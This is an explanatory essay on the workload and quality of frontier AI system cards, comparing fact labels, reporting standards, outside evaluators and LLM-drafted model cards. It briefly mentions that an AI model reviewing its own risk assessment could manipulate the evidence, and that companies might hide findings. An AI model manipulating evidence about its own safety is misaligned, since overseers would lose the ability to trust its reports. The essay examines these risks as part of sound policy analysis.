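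Readers also have to take much of it on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions left the public without most of the material needed to check METR's conclusions.

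Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. These arrangements should improve the reviews, but they won't necessarily save Anthropic's staff time, because someone has to answer the evaluators' questions and the company still writes its own report.

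### A one-page label or a detailed standard?

Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposed a short fact sheet on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a financial interest in light disclosure rules. The sheet could contain:

- the date when the model's training data ends
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
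- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

Only developers of base models would have to publish one. A startup that adapts someone else's model would be exempt, because it may not know how the original developer trained that model.

Perault argues that disclosure rules are hardest on small companies, which may have no lawyer to check filings for errors. Federal courts have also blocked disclosure requirements in two California laws on constitutional grounds, partly because they forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Perault thinks a requirement to speculate about a model's future risks could be struck down for the same reason, while a requirement to list plain facts should be upheld.

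The label would take little staff time to produce because it leaves out nearly everything that requires expert work. Bank B, the hypothetical buyer worried about data leaks, would learn nothing useful from it. Benchmark scores are the most informative item on the list, but companies run the same benchmark under different conditions.

A frontier developer would also save very little staff time if the label were added to existing rules. California's transparency report already covers some of the same facts. The label would save a lot of time only if it replaced the risk summaries and the voluntary system card, which would remove most of the safety information.

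STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers for more detail about each test, including what it measures, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly proposes reporting the context of an evaluation, and describes the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to meaningful transparency.

Suppose a model scores 62% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A label would give only the score. A detailed standard would be more useful to a biosecurity researcher because the developer would also report which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model got, how human experts did, and what score would have changed the release decision.

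Meeting a detailed standard takes more work at first but may save time later, because evaluators know in advance what to record and don't have to search old logs for settings when a release is near. Software could fill in many of the required fields, such as the date, the model version and the number of attempts. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a short card that updates itself and shows readers what has changed.

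In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes using some of the same tools to measure how well a model follows its developer's published rules. Developers could grade adherence automatically and post the results on a live dashboard, so nobody would have to rebuild the same table for each release. Chan admits that it may be unclear what the difference between 95% and 98% adherence means, and that outsiders may lack the time or background to use the results. Developers might also make their rules vaguer to get better scores.

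### Can a language model write the card?

For small models with a published paper, the same information can mostly be produced with less staff time. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested their tool, MCGenie, on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. They removed each model's existing card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, plus the research paper if there was one. Gemini had to fill in a standard template, cite a source for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where it found no relevant information.

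Two language models then checked each section against the cited files, and a third settled disagreements. By this measure, 26 of the 48 cards had no errors. The other 22 each had one to three wrong sections, which together made up about 2% of all sections. In most cases the card didn't match its source, for example by giving the wrong dataset size.

The real error rate could be higher. Toma and colleagues did not confirm the verdicts by hand, and one of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards.

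Even a 2% error rate would be a nuisance in a long system card, because someone would have to check every section to find the errors.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 sets of documents, about half describing models and the rest datasets. Ten language models wrote cards from the research papers alone. Three other language models rated a sample of 500 cards on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how many of the fields in a reference card each model had filled in.

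The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 on model cards and filled in about 79% of the fields. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 but filled in only 22%, so a card can score well even when most of its fields are empty. On average, the models did worst on abstract subjects such as ethical considerations.

Qwen's lead also needs some caution. The researchers had used the same model to find the evidence for the reference cards, so it may have done well partly because it picked out the same kinds of information.

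The computing for automatic drafting costs almost nothing. At the public prices Zhang and colleagues used, the ten models cost between 6 and 80 cents to read a million tokens (word fragments) and write 200,000, which is far more text than a typical research paper. For a frontier developer, the main expense is the staff time spent checking the draft.

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that searches a paper repeatedly until it stops finding useful information. It then fills any empty fields with suitable text based on cards for similar models. Two language models rated its model cards slightly above those written by people (4.33 against 4.29, and 4.46 against 4.33), but two groups of master's students preferred the human-written cards by about 0.2 points.

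Borrowing information from similar models is risky in a safety document. AdaQE-CG does not copy facts such as a developer's name, but it may infer a model's limitations from those of similar models. A reader could easily mistake that guess for a test result.

These studies used language models from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need source material. Toma and colleagues tested MCGenie without the research papers for the 26 models that had one, and it left the recommendations section blank for 20 of them. The system card for a new frontier model is usually the first long account of it, so there is no earlier paper to draw on.

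Judging risk is harder still, because no file contains the answer. For example, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which left the company unsure how high the risk was. A drafting tool can put the test results in a table, but a person still has to decide what they mean and which further experiment would help.

In the invented company from earlier, drafting takes only 60 of the researchers' 225 hours. If a language model did all the drafting and the researchers needed 30 hours to check it, they would save 30 hours, or about 13% of their time on the card.

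No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that AI drafts its system cards, though some of their staff probably use it for routine passages. The clearest disclosure is about using AI as a reviewer. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

Claude may catch weak arguments when it gives a second opinion on an assessment, but it is also the subject of that assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, models may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that lets a model write about its own alignment would need other ways to check the result.

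### Will system cards get worse?

Some people who follow system cards expect them to get worse as AI improves. The risk comes when a model's drafts are no longer obviously bad but not yet excellent, and are just good enough for a busy researcher to approve. Companies in a hurry may also run more of their tests on early versions of a model and never repeat them on the released version.

Stronger incentives to mislead could do more damage. If the true risk rises, a company that wants to call it low has to stretch the evidence further. Governments will probably be more willing to intervene, and a company that believes it is close to winning a race has more to lose from a forced slowdown. It might want to hide the problem from the public, rival countries and even its own employees.

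Mistakes could also become harder for outsiders to notice. Companies will have more research secrets and guard them more closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's work already show. If models become dangerous faster, reviewers will have less time to find a mistake before it matters.

AI can repeat experiments, change one condition at a time and read far more transcripts than a human team could. As governments come to depend on model documentation, companies may put more effort into it, and outsiders will have more reason to check it.

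Mistakes made by drafting tools look easier to fix than a company's incentive to withhold findings. The company can measure how often its tool makes mistakes, and it has good reason to fix them. More thorough analysis helps much less if managers don't want to publish the results.

That makes outside scrutiny more valuable. Reviewers can ask the people who designed a test whether the company has interpreted its results correctly, and they can press the company to give transcripts and code to an evaluator it trusts. A company could also give reviewers access to its best internal models to help them review a long card in the time available.

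Telling whether cards are getting worse requires comparing them over time. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on openness and verifiability. Repeating this comparison every year would show a decline that a review of a single card might miss.

### Which costs would fall?

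| Proposal | Company's writing time | Company's testing time | Work for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic risk reports | Falls if several releases share a report and their cards get shorter | About the same | About the same |
| One-page label | Falls a lot, but only if it replaces longer documents | Falls only for tests run purely for publication | Rises, because buyers must test more themselves |
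| Detailed reporting standard | Rises at first and may fall later | May rise | Falls, because readers can find the details |
| Automatic drafting | Falls, mainly for drafting | About the same | Rises if errors get through |
| Outside evaluation | Rises a little | Falls only if outside tests replace the company's own | Rises |

Automatic drafting is the most direct way to reduce the time staff spend on write-ups, and periodic reports could also reduce it if releases are frequent. Outside evaluation mostly moves work to other organizations, but its independence may make it worthwhile even if it displaces some research there.

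None of these proposals reliably reduces the staff time spent on evaluations. Testing less often is the surest way to do that, and Anthropic has tried it. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because under the shorter interval teams had to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

That is unusually direct evidence from a developer that a safety schedule got in the way of technical work. The frequency of the tests caused the problem, so shorter documents would not have solved it. The longer interval gave teams more time to improve their methods, but a dangerous change between assessments could go unnoticed for up to three months longer.
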